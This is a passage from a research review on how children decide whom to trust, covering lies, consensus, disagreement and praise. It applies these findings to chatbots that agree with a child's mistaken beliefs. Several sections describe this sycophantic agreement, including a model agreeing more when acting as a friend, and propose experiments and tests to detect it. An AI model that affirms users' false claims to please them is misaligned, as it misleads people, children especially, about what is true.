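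Each child looked for a ball in one of two boxes and won a sticker for choosing correctly. Half of the children played with someone who also won a sticker when the child succeeded, and the rest with someone who won one only when the child failed. After some practice rounds, a puppet took over as the other player and watched the experimenter hide the ball. The experimenter then left the room, and the puppet whispered, for instance, "Psst, the ball is in the blue box", and added that it hoped to win a sticker. This hint was wrong, and after the child had chosen a box and seen the result, the puppet gave a second one.

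| Age and puppet's interests | Distrusted the first hint | Distrusted the second hint | Later said the puppet meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, same as the child's | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| 5, opposed to the child's | 6 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 14 of 23 |
| 7, same as the child's | 1 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 11 of 23 |
| 7, opposed to the child's | 11 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |

Children of both ages distrusted the first hint more often when the puppet stood to gain from their mistake. Most still believed it, including 13 of the 24 seven-year-olds, although every child had correctly explained beforehand who would win what. One wrong hint reduced trust much more than the puppet's interests did. Most seven-year-olds rejected the second hint even from a puppet that would have shared their success. One seven-year-old girl followed the second hint because she thought the puppet would expect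 her to distrust it and would therefore tell the truth.

Children seemed more suspicious in an earlier experiment by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini. About half of the five-year-olds doubted an adult who would gain from their mistake, and by age seven almost all did. Stengelin and colleagues think this is because the rules of that game made it clear that the adult's hint might be false. If so, seven-year-olds can reason about a speaker's interests, but often don't until someone suggests that the speaker might mislead them. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* (Stengelin, Hepach and Haun, 2020) reports the same ability in children from a community in Namibia, so it is not confined to Western children.

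### Lies told to be kind

The speakers so far have been either kind and helpful or unkind and misleading. But a person who praises an ugly present is being kind and saying something false. In a 2015 paper, *Children trust people who lie to benefit others*, Fu, Heyman and colleagues found that children trust people who tell such lies.

Mordini (2018), in *Children's Selective Trust Based on Previous Lying Behaviors*, looked at how this trust changes between the ages of four and eleven. Children chose whether to learn something new, such as the name of an object, from a person who had lied or from a neutral person. Older children more strongly preferred to learn from a person who had lied to help somebody, and were slightly less willing to learn from one who had lied for selfish reasons. Children tended not to want either liar as a friend. Because the study compared the kind liar with a neutral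 person, the children may have been rewarding the kindness and overlooking the lie. Comparing the kind liar with an equally kind person who told the truth would show whether the lie reduced children's trust.

Children's moral judgements change in the same direction. Mordini recounts a study in which Chinese children judged lies told to help a group, such as a poor player pretending to be ill so that the team has a better chance. Seven-year-olds disapproved, nine-year-olds were neutral and eleven-year-olds approved. Such approval depends partly on local manners. In *When honesty meets modesty* (2026), Chinese children generally preferred people who told the truth about their achievements, unless they recognised that the liar was being modest.

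A good purpose can even affect whether younger children judge a statement to be false. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* (2025) found that Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more likely to regard an untrue statement as true if it benefited both people than if it benefited only the speaker. Five-year-olds were better than four-year-olds at recognising untrue statements.

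Children also have to learn that people may lie to be liked. In *Being honest won't pay* (2025), children heard stories about a character who had shared cookies selfishly and had to decide what to tell another child about it. Seven-year-olds were beginning to predict that the character would lie to protect his reputation, but five-year-olds were not. By nine to eleven, some children can see that a comforting lie may not serve the listener's interests. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, children of that age were more likely to tell the truth when it would help the other person reach a long-term goal.

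*Prosocial Lies* (2015) found that kind lies increase adults' trust in the liar's good will but reduce their trust in the liar's integrity. A child deciding whether to believe a chatbot needs to judge its integrity, and its good will is a poor guide to that.

### What an agreeable chatbot looks like to a child

A chatbot that always agrees sounds kind, shows no hostility and has no history of playing tricks. A three-year-old takes these as reasons to believe it. A four-year-old can reject what a known liar says, but she can do this with the chatbot only if somebody has told her that it says false things. A six-year-old can distrust a speaker who intends to deceive her, but the chatbot may not have that intention. Even if she is right that it isn't trying to trick her, she may mistakenly infer from this that what it says is true.

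To discount the chatbot's agreement, a child would need to understand that a speaker may say something false to please someone. *Being honest won't pay* suggests that children are only beginning to understand this at seven. Growing older may not make them more skeptical, because the older children in Mordini's study were more willing to learn from somebody who had lied out of kindness. The chatbot's interests are also harder to see than the puppet's. A company may profit when a child enjoys talking to its chatbot and comes back, but nobody explains this to her before the conversation. Even after correctly describing a conflict of interest, about half of seven-year-olds missed it.

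Losing a sticker because of a wrong hint made nearly all the seven-year-olds suspicious. A girl whose chatbot agrees that whales are fish loses nothing at the time. If she discovers the error later, she may not remember the chatbot's part in it. In *Young Children's Source Monitoring and Selective Learning from Problematic Individuals*, Hoff (2016) found that preschoolers remember who was "not nice" or "not smart" better than who was nice or smart, and an agreeable chatbot does nothing unkind for her to remember.

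All of this assumes that children judge a chatbot's intentions as they judge a person's or a puppet's, but some evidence suggests they might not. In experiments by Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt, three-year-olds followed advice from a puppet they knew as the Big Bad Wolf, but did better when they thought they were responding to a mechanical cue. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues found that three-year-olds were more easily misled by a speaker they could see and hear than by one they could only hear. A child who thinks of a chatbot as a machine, or who only reads its answers, may therefore trust it less readily than these studies of kind speakers suggest.

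Warmth may also help children learn. Hoff found that preschoolers remembered more facts from competent and moral people, and were better at remembering who had told them. A child may therefore learn more from a warm chatbot than from a cold one, and may accept its corrections more readily, provided that she does not take the corrections themselves as unkind. A chatbot can be warm without always agreeing, but the experiment with wrong beliefs about capital cities suggests that training a model to be warm can make it less reliable.

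An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would first find questions that each child gets wrong, then have a chatbot either correct her or agree with her, in a warm or neutral tone. A week later they would ask her the questions again. If warmth helps children learn, more of them should give the right answer after a warm correction than after a neutral one. If warmth makes them less skeptical, more of them should repeat the wrong answer after warm agreement than after neutral agreement.

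A chatbot's warmth could both help and mislead a child, and which effect is larger would depend on how often the chatbot agrees with her mistakes. Suppose warmth makes her 15 percentage points more likely to accept what it tells her. If it corrects 80 of her 100 mistakes and agrees with the other 20, its warmth will lead her to accept 12 more corrections and 3 more false confirmations. If it corrects only 20 and agrees with 80, she will accept 3 more corrections and 12 more false confirmations. A chatbot that always agrees never corrects her, so its warmth would make her more certain of mistaken beliefs, such as that whales are fish, though it could still help her remember true facts it tells her, such as how long whales live.

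## Three who agree and one who does not: how children use consensus

When a child cannot check a claim and knows nothing about the people making it, she can still see how many of them agree. Agreement is usually a good guide, because people who looked into a question separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it is a bad one when everybody took the answer from one person. Children begin to follow majorities at two or three, but most do not consider why a majority agrees until six or later, and adults often fail to consider this too.

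### Siding with the majority

Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, in *Going With the Flow* (2009), showed sixteen three-year-olds and sixteen four-year-olds a film of four women with three unfamiliar objects, such as a knee pad, a paint roller and a squeegee. A voice said "Show me the modi". Three of the women pointed to the knee pad and, at the same moment, the fourth pointed to the paint roller. The experimenter then asked the child which object was the modi, and repeated the procedure with three more sets of objects.

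Three-year-olds chose the majority's object 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%. A child guessing among all three objects would choose it 33% of the time. That baseline may be too low, since a child who ignored the object nobody had pointed to and guessed between the other two would choose the majority's 50% of the time. The children also exceeded that rate.

Three pointing fingers might simply attract more attention than one. To control for this, a second experiment with seventeen three-year-olds and sixteen four-year-olds had two women disagree with a third, who pointed with both hands so that each object had two hands pointing at it. Three-year-olds still chose the majority's object 63% of the time, and four-year-olds 80%.

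In both experiments, all but one of the majority then left. The woman who stayed and the dissenter gave different made-up names for four new objects. Across the ask, endorse and explicit judgement questions, children of both ages favoured the woman from the majority 61% to 65% of the time. The preference was mild, and on some single questions the children did no better than chance. For example, three-year-olds in the second experiment accepted her names only 57% of the time. Neither woman had been shown to be right or wrong, so the children's only reason to distrust the dissenter was that she had disagreed with a majority that was no longer there.

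Corriveau and colleagues offer two explanations. Children may think that people who agree with others are more likely to know the answer, or they may find such people more appealing and prefer to learn from them. Children do sometimes go along with a group to fit in. Haun and Tomasello found that in 37% of cases, four-year-olds repeated an obvious mistake that three other children had made, but they did so less when they could answer in private. Children also sometimes conform to groups of robots. Conforming to fit in affects what a child says more than what she believes. It explains less about the modi experiments, where the child had no opinion of her own to give up and the women on film could not hear her.

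### When the majority has been wrong

Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children's Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus*, tested what children do when the majority has previously been wrong. In their first experiment, 63 French children did the pointing task and then watched the same four women name familiar objects. The three who had agreed called a cup a sponge, while the dissenter called it a cup. After four such rounds, the children returned to the pointing task with new objects.

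In the second experiment, 132 other children skipped the first round of pointing, so they could not side with the majority before seeing its errors. For about half of them, the researchers reversed the roles, making the majority right about the familiar objects and the dissenter wrong. The table shows how often children chose the majority's object.

| Age | Exp. 1, before the errors | Exp. 1, after the errors | Exp. 2, majority had been wrong | Exp. 2, majority had been right |
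|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 66% | 52% | 78% |
| 6 | 86% | 72% | 31% | 88% |

The four-year-olds in the second experiment followed the majority about equally often whether it had always been wrong or always been right. They had noticed the errors, since every child named the familiar objects correctly. In Pasquini and colleagues' first experiment, four-year-olds heard just two speakers, one always right and one always wrong, and accepted the accurate speaker's names 88% of the time. An accurate speaker seems to lose most of that advantage when outnumbered three to one.

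Five-year-olds paid some attention to the majority's record, but even when the majority had been wrong, they chose the dissenter's object only 21% of the time, compared with 58% for six-year-olds. Bernard and colleagues suggest that four-year-olds follow a group to belong to it, whereas six-year-olds follow it because they expect it to be right.

But the six-year-olds turned against the majority only in the second experiment. In the first, they had sided with it several times before watching it make four blatant errors, and they still followed it 72% of the time afterward. Bernard and colleagues think these children had come to see the majority as reliable before the errors began. They may also have been reluctant to go back on their earlier choices. Either explanation would matter for an informant that always agrees, because a child will usually hear it agree many times before she catches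 it in a mistake.

Younger children can resist a majority when its failure is more obvious. Wilks, Collier-Baker and Nielsen found that four-year-olds copied one person who had succeeded at a task rather than a group that had failed at it. In *Can Children Balance Majority Size with Information Quality in Learning about Preferences?* (2023), Buchsbaum, Gelpí and colleagues suggest that failing at the current task is a stronger sign of ignorance than making errors on earlier ones.

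### Why only independent agreement counts

A group can be a bad guide even without a bad record. *Does the Majority Always Know Best?* (Einav, 2014) gives the example of a conference delegate who has heard that the talk has moved to another room, so she heads for the stairs while everyone else walks down the corridor. If the others are each following the person in front, only the first of them chose the corridor, and the number of people behind them is no evidence of where the talk is.

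Suppose a child who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question asks two people who are each right 80% of the time. If they answer independently, over 100 such questions they will both be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8), both be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and disagree on the other 32. When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94% of the time. If the second person just repeats the first, they will agree on all 100 questions and be right on 80, so their agreement is no better evidence than the first person's answer alone.

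Each independent source of this quality multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by four, because it is four times as likely to be right as wrong. Two sources that agree make the odds 16 to 1, and so do three against one, because the dissenter cancels one of the three. But if the three all rely on a single source, there is only one independent source on each side, and the odds are even.

More generally, suppose *j* independent sources give one answer and *k* give the other, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the first answer is right is

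p^j(1 − p)^k / [p^j(1 − p)^k + (1 − p)^j p^k].

Buchsbaum and colleagues judge children against this formula. Someone who only passes on what another person said does not add to *j* or *k*.

Agreement is weaker evidence when one person sometimes copies the other, but it is still evidence. If the second person repeats the first half the time and otherwise answers independently, the two are right 86% of the time when they agree. If she repeats the first nine times out of ten, they are right 81% of the time when they agree.

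A reasonable objection to ignoring everyone who passes on a claim is that they may have judged it first. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) note in *The Illusion of Consensus* that readers may take several journalists' reliance on one expert as a sign that the expert is well qualified. Suppose the first person is right 80% of the time. The second knows nothing about the question but is a fair judge of the first, so she repeats all his true answers and only half of his false ones. The answers she repeats are right 89% of the time. Her agreement is informative because she would sometimes have withheld it. If she repeated everything, the figure would be 80%.

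### Whether listeners notice a shared source

Four-year-olds can reject a majority when it is obvious that nobody in it knows the answer. In *Learning from multiple informants*, Kim and Spelke (2020) showed children cartoon characters who said whether a box contained a brush or a key. A character with two friends looked into the box and whispered to them, and all three named the same object. A lone character also looked and named the other object. The children tended to side with the three friends, although only one of them had looked. A new group of children saw a version in which the character with two friends said she would only pretend to know and did not look into the box. These children sided with the lone character.

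Repetition alone did not make an answer more convincing to the children. When the character with friends gave her report three times herself and her friends said nothing, children believed her no more than the lone character. Kim and Spelke suggest that children took the friends' agreement as an endorsement, since people who know a witness are well placed to judge her. Each group had only sixteen children, so the results are tentative.

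Buchsbaum and colleagues found that preschoolers, mostly aged four or five, also consider how a group got its information when choosing between groups of the same size. In one experiment, the children chose between two boxes, each recommended by four paper dolls. They preferred the box whose dolls had all looked inside to the one where only the first doll had looked. In another experiment, three dolls recommended each box without looking inside. Three of the six had each asked a different doll who had looked inside, and the three recommending the other box had all asked the same one. The children preferred the box recommended by the three with separate sources.

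The children did not show this ability when the less informed group was larger. They had no clear preference when three dolls who had looked disagreed with five who relied on one observer, or when four disagreed with six. When one doll who had looked disagreed with seven who relied on one observer, they preferred the box chosen by the seven. An equal mix of two rules, one counting independent observers and the other counting all the dolls, predicted their choices well. Adults given a cartoon version chose in line with the formula, siding with the better-informed minority but splitting evenly when it was one against seven.

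In the largest study of this question, young children did not distinguish shared from separate evidence. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, tested 492 four- and five-year-olds. In the first two of three experiments, a person on video secretly took items from one of two jars, for instance one with mostly red balls and one with mostly yellow. Two or three speakers looked at what was in a cup, out of the child's sight, and agreed on which jar it had come from. The speakers each had a separate ball for some children and passed round the same ball for others. Then either another speaker drew a ball and disagreed, or the child received a ball of the other colour.

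A good reasoner should trust the agreeing speakers more if they saw separate balls. In the first experiment, this difference was 26 percentage points under the statistical model that best described adults. The children's choices differed by about one point, in the opposite direction. The second experiment, which used toy fish and frogs and a simpler procedure, gave much the same result.

In a third experiment, Gelpí and colleagues removed the speakers and let the children see the toys. The children favoured the right jar after seeing three toys of one kind and one of the other, and had no preference after seeing one of each. They could weigh evidence they saw themselves, but struggled to infer what evidence a speaker's claim was based on. Children did better in the experiment with the paper dolls, perhaps because the sources were in view and the child saw both kinds of group side by side.

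From about age six, children consider where informants got their information. Gelpí and colleagues describe an experiment from *Says Who?* (2022), in which Aboody, Yousif and colleagues asked children which way a hamster had run. Six-year-olds trusted testimony based on three original sources more than testimony based on one, but five-year-olds did not. Buchsbaum and colleagues add that six-year-olds believed one person with several independent sources over several people who shared a source, while four-year-olds had no clear preference.

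Children take longer still to realise that people who can see each other's answers may be copying. Einav, in *Thinking for themselves?* (2018), asked 92 children and 20 adults to fill in a picture book about an invented country called Markovia. Two groups of three women, who had all taken a lesson about the country, suggested answers on film. In one group, barriers kept the women from seeing each other's choices. In the other, each woman leaned over to look at the previous answer before giving the same one. Five-year-olds preferred the answers of the women who looked. Six-year-olds had no consistent preference, while adults and children aged eight and nine preferred the answers of the women behind the barriers.

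The five-year-olds may have reasoned that anyone worth copying must know the answer. They may also have failed to see that a woman might copy because she doesn't know the answer or is afraid of looking silly. Einav notes that children only start to explain other people's behaviour by such motives at about eight.

Even adults do not reliably discount a shared source. Yousif and colleagues had 240 adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. A second group read the same set, except that the four positive articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Adults whose four positive articles cited different experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than those who read one article on each side. Adults whose four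 positive articles cited the same expert were still 13 points more confident than those who read one on each side.

The readers were good at identifying the names they had seen cited, so inattention does not explain the result. Yousif and colleagues then replaced the journalists with students writing essays, who lacked the expertise to vet a source, and readers still made no distinction. They did discount repetition when the claim was about something a witness could see directly. Together with the adults' success with boxes and jars, this suggests that people allow for a shared source when they can picture how the information spread, but overlook it when they have only a name in an article.

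### A group that includes the child

In these experiments, the child judges people who have copied each other, but an agreeable chatbot may be copying the child herself. When the girl with the poster says that whales are fish and the chatbot agrees, two sources appear to support the claim, but the chatbot is only repeating what she said.

Suppose a child is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions on sea animals. If a chatbot copies her answer, its agreement leaves her 80% likely to be right. If she thinks it answered independently and is as accurate as she is, she will put the figure at 94%. To be careful, she might then ask two more chatbots. If they also copy her and she counts all four answers as independent, she will put her chance of being right above 99%, though it is still 80%.

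The extra votes can also make her reject a better source. Suppose her teacher, who is right 95% of the time on these questions, tells her that whales are mammals, and the four chatbots disagree. A child who counts heads will side with the chatbots, even though they count as only one source and the teacher is better informed. Going by the two sources' track records alone, the teacher is about 83% likely to be right.

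No experiment described here tested whether children make this mistake when an informant agrees with them. The results with groups of people suggest that four- and five-year-olds would, since they gave the same weight to speakers who had shared one ball as to speakers who had seen three. Older children noticed the copying in Markovia, but the experimenter told them about it and they saw the women lean over to look, whereas a chatbot gives no visible sign of copying.

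On the other hand, the child knows what she typed, so she is better placed to spot the copying than somebody watching a film. Even preschoolers have some grasp that naming something you have just seen takes no special knowledge. In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* (Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), one puppet said which toy animal was under a cup and then lifted the cup, while another lifted the cup first and then named the animal. Both were always right, but 75% of the 64 four- and five-year-olds thought that the puppet who named the animal before looking was the one who would know what was under the last cup. A child could reason in the same way about a chatbot that confirms what she has just told it, provided she realises that her own message gave it the answer.

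Children may also trust their own evidence over any number of speakers who agree. When Gelpí and colleagues gave children a ball or toy that contradicted the speakers, only a little over a third sided with the speakers, compared with about two-thirds when the contradiction came from another speaker. But those children could see what they had been given. A child has usually heard or guessed what she believes about whales, and if she is unsure of it, a second speaker may influence her more.

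She can get an independent second opinion from the chatbot by not telling it her guess, which serves the same purpose as the barriers between the women in Markovia. If she also asks a second chatbot without sharing her guess, its answer gives her more evidence, though less if both systems learned from the same texts and make the same mistakes.

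## Speakers who object and speakers who believe anything

In most experiments on selective trust, two speakers give different names for the same object and don't respond to each other. Outside the laboratory, people often object when they hear something they think is wrong, and their objections are a clue to how carefully they check what they are told. An informant that always agrees never gives a child this clue. Whether she notices that it is missing depends on how she interprets objections.

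### When one speaker contradicts another

Fobert tested this in a third experiment, with 111 children aged five to eight. Over a video call, each child watched two women name pictures of unfamiliar objects. The first woman gave a made-up name and the second gave a different one. For 37 children, the second woman made no comment on the first name. For 35, she disagreed politely, using phrases like "I don't think so". For the other 39, she was rude, saying "She doesn't know what she's talking about." The experimenter then asked the child which name was right.

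The children accepted the name the second woman gave for an average of 3.00 out of six objects when she made no comment, 3.09 when she was polite and 3.18 when she was rude. Guessing would produce an average of 3. Age made no difference.

The children had noticed the rudeness. When they had to choose between the women, they picked the rude one on an average of 1.39 of two questions about confidence and only 0.67 of two about kindness. They did not think her more accurate. When they judged each woman separately on a four-point scale, they again rated the rude one less nice (2.95 against 3.62), but the difference in confidence was no longer reliable. Polite disagreement had no reliable effect on any of these judgements. Fobert made many comparisons and warns that some of the positive findings may be due to chance.

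The scores near 3 rule out a large effect on learning. Allowing for sampling error, the true average could plausibly be about 2.7 to 3.5 for polite disagreement and 2.8 to 3.6 for rude disagreement. In Sobel and Finiasz's review, children chose the more accurate speaker 67% of the time, which would be a score of 4, above both ranges. A weak effect is still possible, such as the one in an earlier experiment where preschoolers sided with a confident speaker 58.8% of the time, which would be a score of about 3.5. Fobert's whole sample was large enough to give her a good chance of detecting an effect of the size she expected from research on confidence. But she compared each group with guessing separately, and with only 35 to 39 children, that chance falls to a little under 50%.

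The spread of the scores makes it unlikely that an average near 3 came from some children always following the objector and others always avoiding her. Guessing on six objects would give a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the three groups had standard deviations of 1.13 to 1.30.

The polite condition is the most relevant to chatbots, and its result is mildly encouraging, since the woman who objected politely seemed to the children about as kind as the woman she contradicted. But the children were only watching and had no opinion about the objects, so being contradicted themselves may feel quite different.

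### When a speaker contradicts the child

Miosga (2020) points out that experiments with unfamiliar objects show how children form beliefs, but in real life children often already have a belief and must decide whether to revise it. Langenhoff, Engelmann and Srinivasan (2023) studied such decisions in two experiments with 218 children and adults, reported in *Children's developing ability to adjust their beliefs reasonably in light of disagreement*.

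In the first experiment, 38 children aged four to six, 38 aged seven to nine and 38 adults followed a picture story about a runaway bunny. One, two or three witnesses told the participant which way the bunny had gone, and the participant said where she thought it was. A character in the story then disagreed and said how many witnesses had told him otherwise. The participant could keep her answer, take his, or say she was not sure and needed more information. The percentages below come from *Disagreement prompts young children's metacognitive reflection* (Langenhoff, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments.

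| Witnesses for the participant's answer v the other answer | Age | Kept own answer | Took the other answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 1 | 4–6 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| 3 v 1 | 7–9 | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| 3 v 1 | Adults | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 2 v 2 | 4–6 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 2 v 2 | 7–9 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| 2 v 2 | Adults | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| 1 v 3 | 4–6 | 8% | 79% | 13% |
| 1 v 3 | 7–9 | 3% | 76% | 22% |
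| 1 v 3 | Adults | 0% | 83% | 17% |

All three groups usually gave way when they had the weaker evidence. The youngest also gave way 41% of the time when they had the stronger evidence, giving up answers backed by three independent witnesses against one. Langenhoff suggests that some of them, mostly four-year-olds, were following a simple rule of adopting the view of anyone who disagrees with them.

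The younger children rarely said they were unsure, perhaps partly because the question required them to put their uncertainty into words, which is hard at this age. In the second experiment, they could ask more witnesses instead. Of 54 children aged four to six, 41% did so when the evidence was equal, compared with 25% when their own was stronger and 20% when it was weaker. They seem to have had some sense of when they needed more evidence.

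Younger children can also judge the reasons that come with an objection. *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* reports that four- and five-year-olds in Germany told good reasons from bad ones, while three-year-olds did not. In a further study of 131 children, four- and five-year-olds considered both the strength of their own evidence and the quality of the other person's reasons before changing their minds. A chatbot that corrects a five-year-old about whales should therefore add that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. This gives her reasons to weigh, which is especially important if the chatbot is wrong and she is inclined to give way.

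Besides changing children's answers, disagreement can lead them to suspend judgement, raise objections or try to reconcile the two claims, according to experiments cited by Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024). Langenhoff compared pairs of children in China, Kenya and the United States who had to make a decision together. In all three countries, the children gave more reasons for their beliefs when they disagreed than when they agreed.

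However, children who doubt their own answer do not always correct it. *The Relationship Between Confidence and Conformity in a Non-routine Counting Task* describes earlier research in which children who were less sure of a wrong answer were no more likely to revise it when someone offered the right one. Children may not seek out disagreement either. A conference abstract published by the Society for Research in Child Development reports that adults place more value than children do on learning from someone who disagrees.

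### When a speaker backs the child

Langenhoff tested the effect of agreement in two experiments, each with 68 children aged four to six. The experimenter explained that only toys called blickets made a machine play music. The child and an adult each put a blue square on the machine, and it played music both times. The experimenter asked the child whether blickets were the blue toys or the square ones. The evidence fitted both answers equally well, yet most children said they were sure of theirs. The adult, who had heard the child's answer, then agreed or disagreed with it.

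In the second experiment, the experimenter introduced the adult as a blicket expert. On a scale from 1 ("really not sure") to 4 ("really sure"), the children's average confidence rose from 3.09 to 3.56 when the expert agreed and fell from 3.53 to 2.41 when she disagreed. The children she agreed with started out less confident than the others, so a drift back towards the average may explain part of the change, but it would not explain why they ended up more confident. In the first experiment, where the adult knew no more than the child, the changes were much smaller. Confidence rose from 3.26 to 3.40 after agreement and fell from 3.24 to 3.03 after disagreement.

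The children then had two minutes to play with a marble run or try to open a box that contained a real blicket, which would have settled the question. The experimenter had secretly made the box impossible to open. Children spent 64 seconds on the box if the expert had contradicted them and 38 seconds if she had agreed. The difference was smaller and not reliable when the adult was not an expert (67 seconds against 48).

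No group had an adult who kept quiet, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from agreement. Disagreement may have made children curious, agreement may have made them complacent, or both. If only disagreement has an effect, a child with an agreeable chatbot is missing a push to investigate that a book wouldn't give her either. If agreement has an effect too, the chatbot makes her less likely to look further than if she had never asked it.

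It was reasonable for the children to become more confident when the expert agreed with them, if she had formed her own opinion. But she spoke after hearing the child's answer, and children this young probably did not consider whether she would have agreed just as readily with the other answer.

In *I'm not a little kid anymore!*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) had 62 Italian children aged about six, eight or ten play a game with a female experimenter. The child and the experimenter each estimated the distance between two dots flashed on a screen, then took turns deciding whose estimate was closer. In one part of the game, the experimenter chose the child's estimate on 90% of her turns, and in the other on 10%. Nobody told the children who was right. A computer generated the experimenter's estimates, which were more accurate on average than those of any age group.

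The ten-year-olds followed a woman more when she gave up her own answer nine times out of ten, although this made her look unsure of it and a child who cared only about accuracy should have followed her less. Zonca and colleagues call this reciprocity, meaning that the children gave her opinions more weight because she had given weight to theirs. Adults do the same in similar games. The six- and eight-year-olds did not change reliably, though their choices leaned the same way, and with only 18 and 21 children in these groups, a small effect would be easy to miss. They chose her estimate on only 27% and 36% of their turns, compared with about half for the ten-year-olds.

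The woman did not lose influence with children of any age by deferring to them. But the children had no way of knowing that their own estimates were worse, so her choices may have looked like good judgement. Her deference would seem gullible only to a child who knew that the answer she had accepted was wrong.

### Judging who is gullible

Sometimes a listener has to judge how well another person guards against being misinformed, which psychologists call second-order vigilance. Suppose a friend tells the girl with the whale poster that sharks have no bones, and says she read it online. The girl can't question the writer, so she has to judge whether her friend believes everything she reads.

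In *The Ontogeny of Second-order Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), Aguirre, Pouscoulous and Mazzarella adapted the standard experiment to study second-order vigilance towards inaccurate statements. Children aged four to eight had to decide whether to accept a gullible or a vigilant speaker's names for unfamiliar objects. They began to trust the vigilant speaker over the gullible one at around six.

That is about two years later than children begin to favour speakers who have been accurate themselves. This makes sense because recognising a gullible speaker takes an extra step. The child has to know that a statement is false, notice that the speaker accepted it, and infer that the speaker may be repeating other people's errors.

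Children seem to do this earlier when the informant is dishonest. The same researchers and Thomas Castelain gave children aged four to seven six tasks. Three tested whether they would trust a dishonest informant, and three tested whether they would trust someone who had believed or doubted a dishonest informant. According to Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant*, children from the age of four to five were more likely to trust the person who had doubted the dishonest informant. In the tasks on dishonest informants, children were more wary of those described as lying or having antisocial intentions than of those described only as mean.

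The earlier age has at least two possible explanations. Children may find it easier to recognize that someone is gullible when they already know somebody is dishonest than when they have to check each statement. Or they may dislike people who side with a liar, which would require no thought about gullibility. Asking the children which person they would rather play with, as well as whom they believe, would help tell these explanations apart.

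A chatbot that accepts a child's honest mistake is accepting an inaccuracy, so age six is probably the better guide to when she might hold this against the chatbot. But being believed yourself is different from watching someone believe a third person. The ten-year-olds in the estimation game gave more weight to a partner who deferred to them. An older child may therefore be better at recognising a gullible chatbot and also more inclined to give its views weight when it agrees with her.

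A child usually won't have the chance to notice that an AI has accepted a false claim from her, because she would have to know already that the claim was false, and then she would have no reason to make it except as a test.

### Saying something false on purpose

A child who knows that spiders have eight legs could tell the chatbot, "I think spiders have six legs", and ask what spiders eat. If it corrects her, she learns that it can disagree with her about spiders. If it agrees, or just explains what spiders eat, she has seen it leave a false statement uncorrected. She should also try a true statement, because a chatbot that contradicted everything would object to the false one too.

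One test is usually enough to expose a chatbot that almost always agrees. Suppose again that a chatbot knows the answer and agrees regardless of the truth with probability π. If its replies are independent, it will correct all of *n* false statements with probability (1 − π)^n. When π is 0.9, it will correct a single false statement only 10% of the time, and two in a row only 1% of the time. When π is 0.5, it will correct three in a row 12.5% of the time. When π is 0.1, that rises to 73%, so passing the test is weak evidence that it never gives in. Its replies to similar statements are unlikely to be independent, so repeating the same kind of test is less useful than these figures suggest.

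The choice of falsehood matters too. A chatbot may correct a well-known error about spiders but accept a more obscure one. If the child writes that whales have feathers, the chatbot may treat this as a joke and play along, as a friendly adult might. Aguirre and colleagues note a proposal that understanding irony depends on second-order vigilance, since the listener has to realise that the speaker doesn't expect to be believed. A fairer test is a plainly stated mistake that another child might really make.

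If the chatbot corrects her, she can object, "No, they have six," to check whether it will drop a right answer under pressure. She should run both this check and the first one on the chatbot she uses, with its usual persona, because the same model can agree far more often when it is acting as a friend.

None of the experiments above had children test an informant in this way, so we can only guess how well they would do it. Children can probably tell true statements from false ones by the time they start school. *Epistemology for Beginners* describes how children become markedly more sensitive, at around five, to whether a statement has been judged true or false. Thinking of the test is harder. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, children who gave more plausible reasons for a belief also suggested better-targeted ways to test it, but asking children to explain their beliefs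 did not improve their suggestions. An adult may first have to show a child how to test an informant.

A child may also explain away the result. Some of the children who watched their own teacher misname a spoon said that she was just pretending, and a child who is fond of a chatbot could make the same excuse for it. Others may decide that the chatbot was being polite. That is closer to the truth, but they still have to work out that a polite "yes" is not evidence that a claim about whales is true.

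Researchers could test whether children trust a chatbot that always agrees by having them tell two chatbots the same thing they know is false. One chatbot would correct them and the other would agree. The children would then choose which one to ask about an animal they had never heard of. If they judge chatbots as they judge people, most four-year-olds should have no preference and most eight-year-olds should choose the one that corrected them. Ten-year-olds would be the most interesting group, because they are old enough to see that the other chatbot is gullible but may still favour it for agreeing with them.

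## The teacher who praises everything

Children also ask other people what they think of their work. When the girl with the whale poster shows it to a chatbot and the chatbot calls it brilliant, how much she can learn from the praise depends on what the chatbot would have written about a bad poster. Many four- and five-year-olds can take this into account after watching a teacher praise good and bad work alike. But children tend to believe favourable judgements over unfavourable ones, and a child who shows a chatbot only her own work may never see it praise anything she knows to be bad.

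### Two teachers and two envelopes

In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) tested 80 children aged four and five. Each child traced two shapes, and the experimenter put the tracings out of sight in separate envelopes. The experimenter then checked that the child could tell good tracings from bad by having her pick the better one in each of two other pairs.

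Next, the child watched two videos in which a boy called Johnny asked a teacher which of his six tracings were good. Three followed the lines well and three clearly did not. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about the three good tracings and "Hm, this one's okay!" about the bad ones. The other said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. Both sounded friendly throughout, and the child had to remember which tracings each teacher had praised.

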